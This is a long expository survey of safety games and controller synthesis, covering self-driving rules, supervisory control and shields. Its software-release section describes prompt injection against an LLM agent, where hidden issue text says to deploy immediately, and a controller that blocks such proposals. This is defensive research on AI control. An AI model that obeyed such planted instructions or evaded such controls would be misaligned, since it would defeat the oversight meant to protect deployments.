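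The third goal matters most for the boxed-in car. In theory the car has lost its game, but it will usually come to no harm because the drivers around it aren't trying to hit it. Marco Faella, whose work the paper reviews, recommends *admissible* strategies for such states. A strategy is admissible if no other does at least as well against every environment and better against some. For a large class of games, the controller can play admissibly by using a winning strategy wherever it has one and, elsewhere, a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated. Bloem and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed falls short of at least one of the four goals.

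Later work put conditions on the assumption itself. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, require three things of it:

- It is *sufficient* if the system can win under it from every state where the two players could win by cooperating.
- It is *implementable* if the environment can keep it from every state, whatever the system does.
- It is *permissive* if it excludes no run that satisfies the guarantee.

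In the biscuit game, the assumption that Ben never takes the *last* biscuit is implementable, sufficient and permissive. Under it, Ana wins from any non-empty jar by taking nothing, and she can't make the assumption false, because Ben can always take nothing too. The assumption that Ben never takes any biscuits is also implementable and sufficient, but it is not permissive, because Ben could take one from a full jar without harm. The assumption that Ben always finds at least three biscuits is not implementable, because Ana can take them.

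For a parity game with n states, Anand and colleagues compute such an assumption in time at most proportional to n⁴. Their assumption can require the environment never to make certain moves, to make others only finitely often, and to keep making moves from a given group if it keeps getting the chance. An earlier method looked for assumptions with the fewest restrictions, which is an NP-hard problem.

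By this standard, the RSS braking limit is stricter than it needs to be. A front car that brakes at 9 m/s² with 200 m of clear road behind it endangers nobody, yet it violates the assumption. A permissive assumption would allow this and forbid only moves that make a collision unavoidable. But those moves depend on every car's position and speed, whereas a regulator can write down a fixed limit and a manufacturer can test it.

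If two controllers rely on each other, each needs a promise from the other. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes two factory robots that must collect material from the same cell. If one stays there for ever, the other can't do its job. In the paper's method, each robot keeps its promise unconditionally, and achieves its goal if the other keeps its promise. Since neither promise depends on the other, neither robot can escape its obligations by making the other fail. RSS has a similar result for roads. If all road users respect the assumed limits and respond properly, there are no collisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up that extends the model to driver assistance, also makes its formal guarantees conditional on everyone complying.

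### Who sets the numbers?

The most serious objection to RSS is that its guarantee depends on accurate parameters, and the car can't observe some of them, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. Suppose the rear car keeps the 62.6 m gap from the example, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 6 m/s despite following every rule.

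Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this problem. A higher limit for the front car makes the assumption fail less often, but it also makes the car behind drive more defensively. With no limit, that car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. This settles who is to blame when a driver exceeds the limit, but it doesn't prevent the crash. Data can help in choosing the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a study that calibrated the model on recordings of everyday driving. It also cites an extension for uncertain perception, since the distance formula assumes both speeds are known.

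*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also objected that RSS states its rules as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. The paper supplied a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The KeYmaera X proof addresses part of this objection for motion along the lane.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formal model partly because test mileage can't establish the level of safety they had in mind. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would mean starting over.

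Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, which is less than 1% of that distance but still enough to show which kinds of crash remain. By the company's own figures, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. They had 13 such crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 340 expected of human drivers, and 73 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 139.

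These counts don't show who hit whom, but most of the crashes may have been other drivers running into Waymo's cars. A rear-end crash between two cars has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers should be in each role about equally often. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but was hit as often as human drivers are, would have about half the expected crashes, or 70, which is close to Waymo's 73.

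Other evidence supports this. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint that analyses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for all operators, found that in rear-end crashes above a threshold of severity, driverless cars hit the car in front about once for every eight times that another car hit them. This is a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in 2026 by early October happened while the car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has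 more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

An automated car might cause some of these crashes itself by braking abruptly. Jang finds no sign of this, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so abrupt braking could also produce the lower figure.

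The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found an overall improvement when it compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. None of these figures is a test of RSS, which is another company's model.

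A car can also contribute to a crash without hitting anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. It satisfied the following-distance rule because it was stationary with nothing in front of it. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got past it safely. Just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to go around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

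## A software release agent: events the controller cannot refuse

The designer of a car's controller may assume that the driver in front will brake no harder than a set limit, because that driver can keep to it. But nobody can promise that a machine won't break down or that a network won't lose a packet. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) sets out *supervisory control*, a theory of what a controller can guarantee when it cannot prevent some of the events in a system.

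The theory describes a system as a sequence of events. An event is *controllable* if the controller can prevent it and *uncontrollable* if it can't. After each event, the controller decides which controllable events to permit next, but it cannot make any event happen. Unlike one of Schneider's monitors, it can refuse a single event without stopping the system.

Let L be the set of all histories that the system can produce and K the set of histories that a specification accepts, including the beginnings of every accepted history. The specification K is *controllable* if, for every history w in K and every uncontrollable event u,

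wu ∈ L ⇒ wu ∈ K.

This condition means that no uncontrollable event leads out of the specification K. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), explain that a controller can confine the system to exactly the histories in K if and only if K meets this condition and contains at least one history. If K doesn't meet it, K still has a unique largest part that does, though this part may be empty. A controller that enforces this part restricts the system as little as possible.

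Their survey illustrates the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each doorway is for either the cat or the mouse, and the controller can close every door except one of the cat's, between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they are still apart, but the controller can't stop the cat from entering room 3, so it has to prevent that state from arising. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave its starting room, then confines the other until the first one returns.

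This is a safety game in which the controller chooses which events to permit, and the environment then picks any permitted or uncontrollable event. The controller can always permit nothing, so the test for removing a state is simpler than it was for the water tank. A state is removed exactly when uncontrollable events alone can lead from it to a bad state. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, notes that a controller that observes everything is easy to find, but proves that finding one with the fewest possible states is intractable.

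### What a monitor sees and what it can prevent

Schneider proved that every policy a monitor can enforce is a safety property. The converse is false, as he knew from his example of a time limit in seconds. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), found the exact condition by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two policies:

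- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

Both are safety properties. A monitor can block logins but cannot prevent failures or clock ticks. It can therefore enforce the first property, because every violation ends with a login, but not the second, because a violation ends with a tick.

In general, a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. Every history that breaks the policy must contain a bad prefix that ends with a preventable action. A computer program must be able to decide whether a finite history can still belong to an acceptable run. And the policy must accept the empty history, since otherwise the system violates it before doing anything. Basin and colleagues also showed that checking whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for policies given as finite automata,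 and undecidable for those given as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack for memory.

The first condition is Ramadge and Wonham's controllability in another form, but Basin and colleagues also require that the monitor never stop a run that complies with the policy. Without that requirement, a controller could enforce the delivery deadline by refusing every request. The largest controllable part of the policy is the set of histories without any requests, so nobody would receive a delivery.

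### An agent that releases software

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026, preprint) applies supervisory control to an agent built on a language model. The agent plans a software change, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human reviewer for approval, and deploys the new version. An incident can trigger a *freeze*, during which publishing a release is forbidden.

The agent also reads text that an attacker may have written, such as an issue description with a hidden instruction to deploy immediately. Gu and Zhu therefore don't trust the language model to follow the rules. It can only propose actions, and a controller between the model and its tools admits or refuses each proposal. An action goes ahead only if it passes four checks: the proposal names a known action, a separate validator accepts its details, the current state allows it, and the controller permits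 it. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the last two checks.

The state is recorded in a *Petri net*, which works like a board game with counters. The squares are called *places* and the counters *marks*. An action can happen only if the marks it needs are on the right places. It removes those marks and puts others down elsewhere. When the reviewer approves a release, a mark appears on the place "approved", and starting the rollout takes it away. If there are no approvals at the start, then at every moment

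unspent approvals = approvals given − rollouts started ≥ 0.

A second rollout therefore needs a second approval. With a yes-or-no entry for "approved", an agent could use the same approval repeatedly. The mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved version, which prevents the agent from using the approval for a different version.

The release net has 20 places and 18 actions. A single mark moves between the places "no freeze" and "frozen" as incidents begin and end. The agent can start a rollout only when there is no freeze, but an incident may begin before the rollout is complete. The controller can always observe where every mark is, so it has perfect information about the model.

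### Safety first, then the ability to finish

Gu and Zhu compute the controller in two steps. The first step removes states in rounds, as with the water tank, and leaves the states from which the controller can guarantee safety.

A controller that refused every proposal from then on would be safe, but the agent might never finish its task. The second step therefore removes states that have no path to a finished state within the remaining set. A task can finish with a live release, a failed check, a rejected review or an aborted rollout. Control theorists call a controller *nonblocking* if it always leaves some way to finish. An uncontrollable event may lead from a remaining state to one that this step removed, so the computation repeats both steps until neither removes anything. A safe, nonblocking controller exists if and only if the initial state remains.

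Nonblocking is a weaker requirement than liveness. The agent must always be able to finish, but it need not ever do so, so one run is not enough to check this. If two sets of states each allow safe, nonblocking control, so does their union. There is therefore a largest such set and a maximally permissive controller, whereas the village that wanted its valve to open at least once had no maximally permissive controller.

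A similar requirement also addresses the problem that a controller can satisfy an assume–guarantee specification by making its assumption false. In *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*, Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) study systems that run forever. For these systems, supervisory control requires that the system and its controller can always meet their liveness goals from where they are. They show that methods from supervisory control solve the synthesis problem without letting the controller falsify the assumption. The computation is more complex, with four nested fixed points instead of three.

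### Five versions of the release process

Gu and Zhu ran the two-step computation on five versions of the release process. In the first four, a release goes live as soon as its rollout completes. The versions differ in whether anyone can abort a rollout, whether a freeze can end, and whether the controller can hold back a rollout's completion.

| Version | Reachable states | Safe | Safe and able to finish | Reached under control | Can deploy? |
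|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller can hold back completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| Same, with an abort action | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| Same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| Same, but completion is uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Same, with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first version, a freeze never ends. A rollout caught by a freeze is safe while the controller holds it back, but it can never finish. The same is true of an unused approval. Since an incident can follow any approval, the controller has to prevent the reviewer from approving anything. The abort action lets a trapped rollout finish but doesn't help with a trapped approval. Once freezes can end, both problems disappear and the agent can deploy.

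However, the first three versions let the controller block the completion of a rollout, which it normally could not do. Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure completes it without a proposal from the agent, so the controller has nothing to refuse. The fourth version models this by making completion uncontrollable.

Two of the 30 reachable states are forbidden. In both, the release went live during a freeze, which is still on in one state and has ended in the other. The first step also removes the two states with a rollout in progress. If a freeze is on, the rollout may complete during it, and if not, an incident may begin before the rollout completes. That leaves 26 safe states, none with a rollout in progress, so every safe controller must refuse to start one. The abort action doesn't help, because the rollout may complete before anyone uses it.

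An approval is now useless, and the second step removes the two states in which the agent holds an approval. Of the remaining 24 states, four record the outcome of a rollout. Rollouts can no longer occur, so the agent can reach only the other 20.

Even this result relies on the controller preventing the reviewer from giving an approval. If the results of the checks and the review are also uncontrollable, as they would be in practice, only the six finished states remain after the second step. The initial state is not among them, so no safe, nonblocking controller exists. A controller that refuses every rollout is still safe, but under it the agent can pass its tests, get approval and then wait forever.

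The fifth version splits the rollout in two. Completion now only *stages* the release, leaving the new version ready but not live, and a separate publish action makes it live. Completion is still uncontrollable, but the controller can refuse to publish. If an incident begins during the rollout, the release waits until the freeze ends. There are 32 reachable states, and the controller can guarantee safety from all except the two forbidden ones. It can always finish from these 30 states, even if the checks and the review are uncontrollable. The only action it has to refuse is publishing during a freeze.

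The controller observed the full state in both the fourth and fifth versions, including every incident as soon as it happened. In the fourth version, it could not respond to an incident once a rollout was under way. The solution was to add another means of control, as with the faster motor for the six-level tank.

The fourth version rules out only a guarantee, so a company might still accept the risk, since incidents are rare and rollouts are often short. With the illustrative rates that Gu and Zhu use elsewhere in the paper, the chance that an incident begins during a rollout is about 2%. A company that accepts this risk can deploy without the extra step, but it no longer enforces the rule against publishing during a freeze.

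The guarantee for the fifth version applies to the Petri net, and carries over to the running system only under four assumptions about how faithfully the net represents it. The guarantee also covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often, so if the reviewer approves software with a hidden backdoor, the controller will let the agent release it.

### When the agent tries again

In the classical theory, an event that the controller refuses does not happen. When the controller refuses a language-model agent's action, the agent receives an error message and may propose the same action again, which requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu found that the maximally permissive controller, which refuses as little as possible in each state, does not always cause the fewest refusals overall, and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

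The paper's example has a start, a room and a goal. At the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability a and to go directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and to leave for the goal with probability 1 − b. If the controller refuses a proposal, the agent chooses again with the same probabilities.

The room itself is safe, so the maximally permissive controller lets the agent in and then refuses the forbidden action every time the agent proposes it. A stricter controller never lets the agent into the room. The expected numbers of refusals are

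ab / (1 − b) for the permissive controller, and a / (1 − a) for the stricter one.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, perhaps because a hidden instruction keeps prompting the agent to propose the forbidden action. On average, the permissive controller then refuses 49.5 proposals and the stricter one refuses 1. As b approaches 1, the permissive controller's average grows without limit, while the stricter controller's stays at 1.

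Limiting the number of calls would cap the cost, but some tasks would then fail. An agent limited to ten calls would run out with probability ab⁹ (about 46%) under the permissive controller and a¹⁰ (about 0.1%) under the stricter one.

Stricter control can also be worse. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, the agent nearly always tries to enter the room and behaves well inside it. It needs 2 calls on average to reach the goal under the permissive controller and 100 under the stricter one.

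The best choice therefore depends on what the agent is likely to propose. Suppose a refusal costs 1 and an admitted call costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and write J(s) for the lowest expected cost of finishing from state s. Gu and Zhu prove that a controller minimises the total cost if, in each state s, it permits a safe action leading to state t exactly when

c + J(t) ≤ 1 + J(s).

The controller refuses the action when the cost of admitting it is higher than the cost of refusing it and letting the agent choose again. This rule only removes permissions from the maximally permissive controller, so a poor estimate of the agent's behaviour can raise the cost but cannot make the controller unsafe.

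In the release process, the rule can determine whether the tests or the security scan runs first. Suppose that, once the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent proposes to deploy with probability h and to run the scan otherwise. The agent is assumed to behave better if the scan runs first, needing 1/0.85 proposals on average to get to the tests. Before either check has run, it needs an average of 1/0.425 proposals to get to the scan. When the agent first proposes the tests, the controller can admit them and expect 1/(1 − h) further proposals before both checks have run, or refuse them and expect 1/0.425 + 1/0.85, which is about 3.5. Refusing is better if h is above 43/60, or about 72%. With h at 98%, premature proposals add about 24 refusals per task under the maximally permissive controller and about 1 under the controller that refuses the tests until the scan has run.

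These calculations assume that a refusal doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A real language model might learn from the error message, repeat the same call indefinitely or give up. Gu and Zhu did not measure how often each happens. The safety guarantee does not depend on this assumption, because it covers every possible sequence of proposals.

### A simulated attack

Gu and Zhu also simulated hidden instructions that tell the agent to deploy immediately. A script, not a language model, proposed the actions. At each step, it followed the hidden instruction and proposed starting the rollout with a probability that ranged from 0 to 50%. When it did not follow the instruction, it proposed a legitimate action two steps too early 15% of the time and the correct next action the rest of the time. Gu and Zhu ran 10,000 episodes for each attack probability and compared three designs: one that executed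 every proposal, one with a classifier that missed either 10% or 30% of the malicious proposals, and one that admitted only actions the Petri net allowed.

The classifier reduced the number of rollouts without approval but didn't eliminate them. Even without attacks, they occurred in about 15% of episodes, because the script sometimes proposed the rollout too early and the classifier checked only for malicious proposals. With the Petri net, no rollouts occurred without approval at any attack rate. The script still completed every task, although the Petri net refused about 1.5 of its legitimate proposals per episode.

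The number of unapproved rollouts was certain to be zero, because the net does not allow a rollout without an approval. The simulation included no incidents, so it did not test the freeze rule or the controller that Gu and Zhu had computed to enforce it. The perfect completion rate is weak evidence about real agents, because the script always continued after a refusal.

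## A coin under one of two cups: controllers that do not see everything

The release agent's controller could see every mark on its Petri net, and Ana could see every biscuit in the jar, but real controllers often see less. In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) mention sensors of limited precision and programs that cannot read each other's private variables. In a game of *imperfect information*, the controller receives an *observation* instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation.

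### A game nobody can be sure of winning

Ben hides a coin under one of two cups, and Ana must lift the empty one. If the cups are glass, she always succeeds.

If the cups are opaque, Ana has no winning strategy. Under a deterministic strategy, one that involves no chance, she always lifts the same cup, and Ben may have put the coin under it. But Ben has no winning strategy either, because he has to hide the coin before Ana chooses, and she may lift the other cup. The game is therefore not determined. It has only two cups and lasts one round, unlike the undetermined games that Bojańczyk warned about.

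Knowing Ben's whole plan would not have helped Ana when she faced seven biscuits on her turn, but it would help her here. If she knew that he always uses the left cup, she could lift the right one. The equivalence that Abadi, Lamport and Wolper proved between their two standards does not extend to controllers that cannot see what the environment has done.

Ana's guarantee does not depend on what Ben can see, because it has to cover every sequence of moves he could make, including one he finds by luck. The survey *Games with Imperfect Information* argues that whether the controller has a deterministic winning strategy does not depend on whether its opponent sees the exact position.

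### Choosing at random

If Ana picks either cup with probability 1/2, she is safe with probability 1/2 wherever Ben puts the coin. She cannot do better, because if Ben also chooses at random, any choice of hers succeeds half the time. If they play ten rounds and a single mistake loses the game, she survives with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

Repetition would help her if she had to find the empty cup only once and could keep trying. Her chance of failing ten times in a row would be 1/1024, and she would eventually succeed with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues analyse a six-state game of this kind in which no deterministic strategy guarantees success, but random guessing succeeds with probability 1.

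In safety games, randomness never achieves this. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a controller that can stay safe with probability 1 can also stay safe with certainty, without choosing at random. This holds because a violation takes only finitely many steps. If a random strategy could ever produce a violation, the environment could make its own moves in the sequence leading there, and the controller would make the rest with positive probability. A strategy that is safe with probability 1 therefore never makes a dangerous move, and the controller can replace each random choice with any one of the moves it might have made.

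### Moving at the same time

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and both step aside at the same moment. If they choose the same side of the corridor, they collide. Each knows the exact state but not the other's current move. This is the coin game with the other person's step in place of the coin. We can turn any game with simultaneous moves into a game with turns by letting the environment move first and hiding its move until the controller has chosen.

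Perfect information therefore requires both sides to take turns as well as see the state. When both sides move at once, the algorithm for the water tank still finds the states from which the controller can guarantee safety, because it looks for one valve setting that is safe for every change in level. But an environment that does not see the controller's choice may be unable to force a violation from the remaining states, so there may be states, as with the opaque cups, from which neither side can be sure of winning.

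### Remembering where the coin went

Now suppose Ben has to show Ana where he puts the coin before he covers it. She can win by remembering one bit, left or right.

She needs that bit because, when she chooses, she sees two covered cups wherever the coin is. A strategy based only on her current observation therefore always lifts the same cup. Positional strategies are enough in every finite safety game with perfect information, but not here. Raskin (2006), in *Controller Synthesis and Implementability Issues*, gives another such safety game, in which a single observation covers states that require different moves.

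The controller that had to copy the environment's *a* or *b* would not need memory if the state recorded the earlier choice. Recording more in the state does not help here, because the state already includes the coin's location, which Ana cannot see.

### Keeping track of what is possible

A controller with partial observation can keep track of its *knowledge set*, the set of states it cannot rule out. Suppose this set is K, and the controller makes the move a and then observes o. The new set is

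K′ = { t : t fits the observation o, and a can lead from some state in K to t }.

The controller can work out this set from its own moves and observations. The knowledge sets can therefore serve as the states of a new game with perfect information, in which a set is bad if it contains a bad state. Chatterjee and colleagues credit this construction for safety to Reif (1984), who studied games whose positions are partly private to each player in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*. They extended it to a much wider class of requirements and proved that the controller has a deterministic winning strategy in the original game if and only if it has one in the new game.

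Play could have reached any state in a knowledge set with the same moves and observations, so a move that is unsafe in even one of them could cause a violation. The method therefore rules out no strategy that guarantees safety. In the coin game with opaque cups, the knowledge set is {coin left, coin right}, and neither lift is safe in both states. If Ben shows the coin first, the set contains only one state and Ana has a safe move.

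The nine-level water tank shows that safety can depend on what the controller observes. Suppose the controller knows the valve's position and how long the valve must hold, but has no gauge. In each step, the range of possible levels grows by two if the valve is open and by one if it is closed. Even if the controller knows the starting level, at least ten levels are possible after nine steps. Only nine levels are safe, so no controller without a gauge can guarantee safety for more than eight steps.

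Suppose the tank also has a light that is on when the level is 4 or higher. Whenever the valve is free, the controller sets it to open if the light is off and to closed if the light is on. These moves are all among the safe ones found earlier for a controller that sees the exact level. The tank therefore stays safe forever from all 45 states of the original winning region, and an exact gauge would add no more states.

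If the light comes on at level 5 instead, the controller cannot guarantee safety from any state. It has to close the valve at some point or the tank may overflow, and it can do so safely only at level 4 or above. The level may then fall to 4, with the light off. If the valve stays closed and the light stays off, the possible levels over the next three steps are

{4}, then {3, 4}, then {2, 3, 4}, then {1, 2, 3, 4}.

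Opening the valve at any of these times is unsafe, because the level may still be 4. Once level 1 is also possible, the controller has no safe move, because keeping the valve closed could make the tank run dry.

Both lights give the controller one bit per step, but only the first distinguishes level 3, where it is safe to open the valve, from level 4, where it is not. An engineer choosing a sensor therefore needs to know which states require different moves, and more precision elsewhere on the scale would not help.

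### The cost of hidden states

A game with 20 states can have up to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty knowledge sets. The tank has 54 states with a safe level, which could give about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ sets, but the observations rule out most of them.

No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) shows that solving safety games with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete. This means that they can be solved in exponential time and are at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. With perfect information, safety games can be solved in time proportional to the size of the graph.

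The hardness result goes back to Reif's paper. Chatterjee and colleagues cite the paper for games in which the controller must reach a target and the graph is written out in full. Reif also described games that are as hard as any reasonable game of incomplete information, and proved that deciding who wins them from a given position takes doubly exponential time.

Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the proof uses a game in which the controller must simulate a computer whose memory is a tape. A tape of 20 cells with three possible symbols per cell has about 3.5 billion possible contents, too many to include as states of a small graph. At each step, the controller has to announce the symbol that the computer is about to read. Before play begins, the environment secretly picks one cell to check. The hidden part of the state records only that cell's number and current symbol, which have 60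 possible combinations. The controller loses if it misreports that cell, and because it doesn't know which one the environment picked, it must report every cell correctly. A small graph can therefore force the controller to keep track of a tape with billions of possible contents.

Hidden states also remove the apparent advantage of safety games over parity games. Berwanger and Doyen showed how to convert any parity game with imperfect information into a safety game with imperfect information that is at most polynomially larger. They use the hidden part of the state to build counters that can count to values exponential in their size.

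Many games are easier than the worst case, because an algorithm can skip most of the knowledge sets. If a controller can win knowing only that the state is in K, it can also win knowing that the state is in a smaller subset of K. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets, which form an antichain, like the hardest winning states that Geeraerts and colleagues stored.

Suppose that the valve is closed and free in the tank whose light comes on at level 4. The winning knowledge sets are the 7 non-empty subsets of {1, 2, 3} if the light is off, and the 63 non-empty subsets of {4, …, 9} if it is on. The two largest sets, {1, 2, 3} and {4, …, 9}, represent all 70, because every other winning set is a subset of one of them.

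As with perfect information, the algorithm works in rounds. It starts with the set of all safe states. In each round it looks for the largest sets from which some move leads to a knowledge set contained in one of the stored sets, whatever the controller observes next. It never builds the full game of knowledge sets. The worst case is still exponential, and Chatterjee and colleagues give only indirect evidence that the algorithm saves work in practice. They mention promising first experiments with antichains, but on a related problem about finite automata.

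### Two controllers in separate rooms

In *distributed synthesis*, several controllers each receive their own observations and must meet a requirement together. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable in general, even for two controllers, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether suitable controllers exist. In *Information Tracking in Distributed Games* (2010), Berwanger and Kaiser trace a forerunner of this result to Peterson and Reif in 1979.

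A single controller can summarize everything it has observed as one of finitely many knowledge sets. With two controllers, each also has to account for what the other may have observed, what the other may infer that the first has observed, and so on, possibly without limit.

One way to sketch the proof is to put each controller in its own room, with a bell that the other cannot hear. The environment rings the bells. At each ring, the controller has to print the next line of a calculation by some fixed computer program. Each line records the program's whole memory at one step. There are four rules:

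- Each controller's first line shows the program's starting state.
- If both controllers print the same-numbered line at the same time, the lines must be identical.
- If one controller is exactly one line ahead when both print, its line must follow from the other's by one step of the program.
- No line may show that the program has halted.

A finite monitor can check these rules as the symbols appear, because one step of the program changes only a few neighbouring symbols.

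If the controllers could hear both bells, they could both print the same false line without being detected, as long as they had always been level. But a controller that hears only its own bell can't tell whether the other is level with it or one line behind. When it prints its second line, the other may be printing its first, which has to be correct, so the second line must be correct too. The same argument applies to every later line.

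Both controllers therefore have to print the true calculation, and they can obey the fourth rule forever if and only if the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would decide this, so no such algorithm exists. All four rules are safety properties, so the problem remains undecidable even when the requirement is a safety property.

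A designer can still search for a pair of controllers with a fixed amount of memory, since there are only finitely many such pairs. But if the search fails, a pair with more memory might exist.

### Shields for agents with a limited view

Two agents can make moves that are unsafe together even if both see everything. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, which either can safely enter if the other waits. A central shield could check both proposed moves and block them only if both robots try to enter. If the robots cannot communicate, each needs its own shield, and every combination of moves the two shields permit must be safe. At least one shield must therefore bar its robot from the cell in advance.

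In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) built shields for agents that also have a limited view. In their experiments, each agent on a small grid has to reach its own target, and two agents collide if they are in the same cell after a move. An agent sees the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target. It cannot communicate, and it chooses at random among the moves its shield permits.

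The table gives results for two agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield *fails* when it cannot offer an agent any move that is guaranteed to be safe given the shield's information.

| Viewing radius | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | Both reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 1 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
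| 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 0 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |

Reducing the radius from 2 to 1 makes little difference, but at radius 0 the permissive shield has no safe move to offer in about a third of runs. With three agents on the same grid, it fails this way in 2.2% of runs at radius 2 and 41.4% at radius 1. The absence of collisions is less reassuring in these cases, because a shield that has failed no longer guarantees safety.

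A safe combination of moves always exists, even in these failures, because agents in different cells cannot collide if they all stay where they are. The cautious shield never fails, but it mostly keeps the agents still, so they make little progress, much like a program whose monitor halts it at once. The permissive shield works out the largest sets of moves that it can give the agents in each possible state. An agent that cannot tell some of these states apart can use only the moves that appear in its set for all of them, and there may be none. Yang and Yoshida list a better way of dividing the moves among the agents as a future improvement.

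Yang and Yoshida also show that memory can make up for missing observations. In one example, two agents with a radius of 0 start in known positions, and their observations never change. A shield based only on the current observation cannot help them. Yang and Yoshida's shield instead counts the steps since the start, just as Ana remembers where she saw the coin, and guides both agents through a fixed sequence of three safe positions to their targets. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the probability of a collision or a shield failure is zero.

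Computing a shield from knowledge sets is slow even for a single agent. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reports computation times for four kinds of grid problem. In one, an agent crosses a maze with traps. It isn't sure where it started, each move takes it one or two cells, and it can see only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. Computing the shield took 6,314 seconds with 257 states. With 401 states, it had not finished after 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. The transitions in these problems are random rather than adversarial, but this makes no difference to a strict ban on traps, since any move that might lead into one is unsafe, however small the probability.

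Carr and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of the maze, and computing a shield for each. Each part also includes the states the agent could enter next when it leaves. During a run, each shield checks the possible states within its part, and the agent may make a move only if all the shields permit it. Computing the shields this way for the 401-state maze took 1,605 seconds.

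The published timings for this method support a smaller increase in environment size over earlier methods than the two orders of magnitude the paper claims. Among the problems for which the paper gives both sizes, the largest improvement was from 9,690 states with the single-shield method to 49,235 with the method by parts, about five times as many. The proof that the combined shield is safe shows only that no permitted move leads to a bad state, not that the agent always has a permitted move. The controller of the six-level tank had this difficulty when it had to prevent both overflowing and running dry.

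In learning experiments, agents without a shield broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Agents with either kind of shield never broke it. After training, the shielded agents succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agents in 40%. The shields required a model that included every possible transition, but not the probabilities of those transitions. Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may break the rule if the possible transitions in the real environment differ from those in the model.

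## Containing an arbitrary program: models that are not finite

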